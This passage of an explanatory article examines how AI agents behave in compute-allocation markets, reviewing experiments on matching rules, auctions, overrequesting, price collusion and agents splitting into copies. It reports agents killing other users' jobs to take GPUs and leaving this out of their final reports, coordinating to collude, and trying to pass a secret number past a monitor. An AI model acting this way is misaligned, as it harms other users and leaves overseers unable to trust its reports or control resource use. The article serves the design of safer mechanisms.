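Sivan and colleagues also consider VCG, under which each job would pay for the value of the work it displaced. A small job would cost almost nothing, and an impossible job would no longer raise everyone's price. But users would find VCG's bills harder to follow than one posted price.

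For now, Google relies partly on company policy, which lets teams put their own needs first but forbids them from intentionally disrupting others. The policy may deter an engineer from submitting a job designed to fail, but it doesn't cover an engineer who honestly queues a job too large to place, which can have the same effect on prices.

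## How do AI agents behave under these rules?

Google's automated bidder only works through a queue of jobs people have submitted. An agent built on a language model could decide for itself what to request and how much to bid. Researchers have tested such agents mostly in simulated markets, where they know what each outcome is worth to an agent and can compare that value with the one it reports.

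### Ranking options without money

Under some rules, participants only rank their options. For example, a centre could ask five units to rank five time slots on a cluster and then give each unit one slot. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested five such rules on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It ran 100 trials of each setting, with five agents applying for five places as job seekers, pupils or parents. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which made profitable lies as easy as possible to find.

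Under the *Boston mechanism*, which Boston once used to assign pupils to schools, every acceptance is final. An applicant who lists a popular school first and is rejected may find that their second choice is already full, so they can do better by listing the second choice first. The agents misreported heavily under this rule, and those that did usually got a better place than they would have if everyone had been honest.

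Under *deferred acceptance*, every acceptance is provisional until the end, so an applicant rejected by their first choice can still displace someone with lower priority at their second. Under *random serial dictatorship*, participants take turns, in random order, choosing from what is left. Applicants can't gain by lying about their preferences under either rule.

| Rule | Strategy-proof for applicants | Honest rankings, AI agents | Honest rankings, people |
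|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Deferred acceptance, adjusted for efficiency | No | 87% | about 70% |

The agents were more honest under the strategy-proof rule than under the adjusted one, as theory predicts, but people were more honest under the adjusted rule, even though lying can benefit them there. The comparison between agents and people is most direct for the two versions of deferred acceptance, because Hoshino and colleagues reused the instructions from an experiment with people. The figures for the lottery rule come from studies with different instructions.

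Agents did not always rank honestly, even when the rule was strategy-proof. Under top trading cycles, a more complicated rule in which applicants in effect swap priorities, Gemini's rankings were mostly honest only 70 to 90% of the time. Some agents named the rule they faced and its dominant strategy, although the prompt mentioned neither. They may have been recalling a textbook, in which case a centre that invents its own rule can't count on the same honesty. Letting units choose in a fixed or random order looks like the safest of these rules for AI units, since it is simple and doesn't require them to care about money.

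Agents reached stable matches less often when they bargained freely than under deferred acceptance. A match is stable if no applicant and place would both prefer each other to what they got. Deferred acceptance produced a stable match in at least 86% of trials in every setting, while agents that negotiated in randomly assigned pairs never reached one in more than 60%.

### Bidding for a single item

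In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. This is VCG for a single item, so bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with published results from human bidders in seven kinds of auction. In second-price auctions, people tend to bid above their value. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku did the same, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the small model Llama-3-8B mostly bid below theirs. GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five that reasons at length before answering, bid its value almost exactly.

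The auction format affected people and the three larger models that don't reason at length in much the same way. They all strayed further from the best strategy in first-price auctions, where winners pay what they bid, than in second-price ones. They did better in clock auctions, where the price rises and bidders only have to decide when to drop out.

GPT-5-mini's accuracy helps a centre only if the rule makes honesty the best strategy. In a first-price auction with five bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, the equilibrium bid is four fifths of the bidder's value. A more capable model will therefore be better at understating its value under a pay-your-bid rule like Mirage's.

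Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran a VCG auction in which three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. Over 30 trials, Llama 4 Scout always bid exactly 90 when it held the highest value. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so once, and its other bids ranged from 75 to 100. The item still went to the agent that valued it most in all 60 trials, because even a bid of 75 beats 65. A centre that checked only who won would therefore have missed the difference between the two models. If the second bidder had valued the item at 85, some of the smaller model's bids would have lost.

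Both models are small and old by now, and each auction had a single round in which the bidders could not talk to each other. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about collusion, the main weakness of VCG when people bid.

### Asking for too much compute

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether AI agents overstate their private needs for compute, tokens or budget to a centre in the same organization. The closest is an experiment by Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. Five agents that generated images, text, video, code and speech shared a server with a capacity of 20 teraflops, or 20 trillion operations a second. In each of five rounds, every agent asked for between 2 and 8 teraflops. If the requests added up to a total *T* above 20, an agent that had asked for *x* received

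*x* × (20/*T*)²

If all five agents ask for 4, they each get 4. If one asks for 8, *T* is 24, and that agent gets 5.6 while the others drop to 2.8. Asking for 8 is each agent's best choice whatever the others do, but if all five do it, each gets only 2 and half the server's capacity goes to waste.

Huang and colleagues tried three prompts. One told the agents to put their own results first, another to put avoiding an overload first, and the third gave both goals without ranking them. The agents asked for too much under all three, though less under the last two. Some kept their requests high and left the others to cut back, even though every agent saw a report on the losses after each round.

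These agents had no private needs to misstate, because more compute always improved their scores. They asked for too much under a rule that rewarded it, as the human subjects did under proportional rationing. It is still an open question whether an agent that needs 40 chips would tell a centre that it needs 80.

An agent may also be wrong about what it needs. *R³-Bench* (2026) gave six leading models six problems to solve within one shared budget. When the budget was very tight, the models missed problems they could have solved, mostly because they had used too much of it on others. When it was looser, they more often stopped after making partial progress. An honest request from an AI unit can therefore be a poor forecast, so it would be wise for a centre to check it against metered use.

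### What a charge means to an agent

In most of the auction experiments, the agent is prompted to maximize its profit, which is why it gives a dollar of charges the same weight as a dollar of results.

Under such instructions, a charge can change what agents do. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, three agents queued for one GPU. Each had a ten-hour job in two stages, but the price rose from 30 dollars an hour to 150 after the first 20 hours. An agent that finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, the first agent did so, always to help the third. When moving another agent was free, the first and third agents tended to take turns until they had used up the cheap hours, and the second couldn't afford to finish. When it cost 80 dollars, they cooperated only briefly, and fewer trials ended with an agent unable to finish.

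Nobody seems to have run the matching test with agents told only to complete a task, but it is fairly safe to infer that most would ignore a charge. A hard limit on credits should restrain them, as long as they can't get around it.

Agents sometimes get around limits when they have the means. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models ordinary tasks on machines where another job was already using something they needed, such as disk space, a software licence or GPU memory. The agents had permission to stop other programs but no information about who owned them. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its task and the other job failed. In one case, GPT-5.5 found that a working service was using the GPU it needed for a training job. It shut the service down and reported only that training was running. Instructing agents to leave existing tasks alone made this behaviour less common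 but did not eliminate it. Only ten of the 268 cases involved GPUs, and a well-run cluster wouldn't let its users stop other people's programs. But if agents can take chips without requesting them, prices and quotas won't limit how many they use.

One way to make prices affect how agents behave is to separate the bidder from the worker. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which each agent buys a partly finished task, improves it and sells it on. A language model does the work, and a small network trained on profit decides what to bid. The market had higher success rates than a central controller and kept costs low. But when only one agent could bid at some stage, it offered almost nothing, and the agents before it couldn't cover their costs. In the second-price auctions, the researchers fixed each bid at the network's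 own valuation, so those results don't show whether agents would choose to bid honestly.

A centre can also run an auction without asking agents for a price. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026), four sizes of the Qwen3 model competed for tasks by submitting short plans. The system estimated the cost of each plan from its length and the model's price per token, and other agents helped judge the plan's quality. Compared with giving every task to the largest model, this cut that model's workload by 52% and total cost by 35%, and slightly more answers were correct. The agents can't overstate what a task is worth, because they don't report a value. They could perhaps write shorter plans to look cheaper, but the experiment gave them no particular reason to do so.

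### Copies that keep prices where they want them

Two units that run the same model may not need to communicate to collude. Yao, Chen and Zhang tested this in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), using Gemini Pro and a rule that, like Tycoon's, divides a resource in proportion to bids. In their basic case, the whole resource is worth 2 to each of two agents. In equilibrium, each bids 0.5 and gets half the resource, for a net gain of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but gains 0.9.

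Yao and colleagues told some agents to think only of the current round, and these agents settled at the equilibrium. They told others in the prompt that all the agents would gain by cutting bids together, and that they should punish a rival that bid high. These agents lowered their bids within a few rounds. This shows that agents can carry out such a plan, but not that they would have thought of it themselves. If agents did this in a centre's auction, the division of compute would stay the same but the price would fall by four fifths, making a severe shortage of chips look mild.

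The cooperation broke down when there were more than two agents and each could see only the total of all bids. A centre can therefore make collusion harder by hiding individual bids, as Mirage's operators did to stop underbidding. Hiding bids doesn't help with only two bidders, since each can subtract its own bid from the total.

Agents that sell goods have reached high prices without such detailed coaching. In a pilot for *Sticky Collusion* (2026), pairs of agents running GPT-6-Luna set prices for 30 periods in a market where the competitive price was 1.47 dollars and a monopolist would have charged 1.93. Three of the five pairs settled near the monopoly price, and the other two charged even more. The three colluding pairs stayed near the monopoly price for all of the next 30 periods. Replacing one agent with a fresh copy reduced that to 9 periods in 30, and replacing both reduced it to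 one. But the new agents started with even higher prices, so replacing agents disrupted the collusion without making prices competitive.

The number of agents and their instructions make a large difference to prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that two patient agents raised prices by 22%, three by 36% and five by only 3%. When one of two agents cared only about the short term, the increase was 10%. Pitting a language model against a simpler learning program prevented lasting collusion. In Huang and colleagues' version, three sellers could also send each other messages. Prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs with a plain prompt, none with advice to think long term, and three with both that advice and a patient personality. With five runs each, those differences could easily be chance.

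AI agents can end up colluding without anyone asking them to. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) used software to revise agents' prompts to increase the agents' earnings. The revised prompts led to steadier collusion, including in markets new to the agents. A team that tunes its compute-buying agent to get more chips per credit could cause collusion in the same way without knowing it.

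These sellers all gain from high prices, whereas units that buy compute gain from low ones. Copies of one model might hold down their bids for chips as readily as they hold up prices. This is an inference, but Yao and colleagues' result suggests it. Their agents also tended to assume that a rival valued the resource as they did. That guess would often be right for two copies with the same instructions and similar work, which would make coordination easier.

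Using different models might break up such coordination, but it can also make overloads more frequent. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) finds this effect among agents that decide independently whether to use a scarce resource, without knowing its capacity. This risk matters less in a market with a clearing price, which keeps total use within the supply however the agents behave.

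### One unit posing as several

Max-min fairness is strategy-proof only if the centre knows how many units there are. A team of people can't easily split in two, but an AI unit can start another copy of itself in seconds. Suppose the centre divides its 100 chips among A, B and C by max-min fairness, so each gets 33.3. If C registers as two units that ask for 20 chips each, it gets all 40 chips it can use, because both requests are below the new cap of 30. A and B drop to 30 each, and the organization's total falls from 633 dollars an hour to 610. Giving every registered unit the same number of credits has the same weakness.

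Splitting can also defeat VCG when jobs need large bundles. Suppose A has a job that needs all 100 chips and is worth 600 dollars an hour, while B has two jobs that each need 50 chips and are worth 200 dollars an hour. A should win, because B's jobs are worth only 400 together. But if B registers as two units and each claims its job is worth 600, both win. Neither pays anything, because the other's claim alone would match A's 600, so neither displaces any value. Two separate units would have to collude to do this, but B can do it alone.

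Nobody seems to have tested whether AI agents would discover this, so the danger is an inference from how the rules work. The remedy is to attach credits to something an agent can't create. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that does this to stop attackers from running up an agent's token bill. The system sets the list of tasks and the token budget for each before the agent starts. The agent can change its plans within a task, but it can't add another task with its own budget. Google's market also gives some protection, because a business unit's weight doesn't grow when it creates another team. A team that split in two could still take chips from other teams in its unit, but not from the rest of the company.

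### Are markets safer with agents or with people?

The best evidence for using agents is that experiments have found them honest under simple strategy-proof rules. Other advantages are plausible but untested. An agent could reconsider its bids every minute, which Mirage's users lacked the patience to do. A centre can also copy an agent and test how it bids against a rival that departs from the other bidders' pattern. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) used such tests to distinguish tacit collusion from ordinary market power, which had both produced similarly high prices.

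Agents also leave a record of their work, which can reveal their intentions. In the GPU queue, the first agent wrote in its reasoning that it was "creating an ally", something a division manager would be unlikely to admit to the centre. Xie and colleagues had another model read the complete record of each run to judge whether the agent had interfered with the other job on purpose. They checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and found 98% were right. The agents' own final messages were much less reliable, and in 31.9% of the successful takeovers they mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it.

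Agents may become less frank if they learn that their reasoning can lose them chips. Huang and colleagues also tested whether one agent could get a secret number to another past a monitor that blocked anything numerical. The agent failed in all ten runs, but the test used GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards, so the result offers little reassurance about stronger ones.

The main argument that markets are more fragile with agents is that agents can find exploits faster. One person needed about a week to find the split bid that beat Mirage's new rules. An agent could try thousands of bids against a simulated auction in an afternoon and share whatever worked with every other copy of itself. This is an inference, and the matching experiment gives it mixed support. Agents exploited the Boston mechanism well, but they often did worse by lying under the adjusted version of deferred acceptance.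 More capable models will presumably make fewer such mistakes.

Replacing a model could also change how a market works, even if the rules stay the same. Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.1 8B faced the same auction with the same instructions, but only one was reliably honest. A centre should test its rule again whenever it changes the model behind its agents, using bids whose true values it knows.
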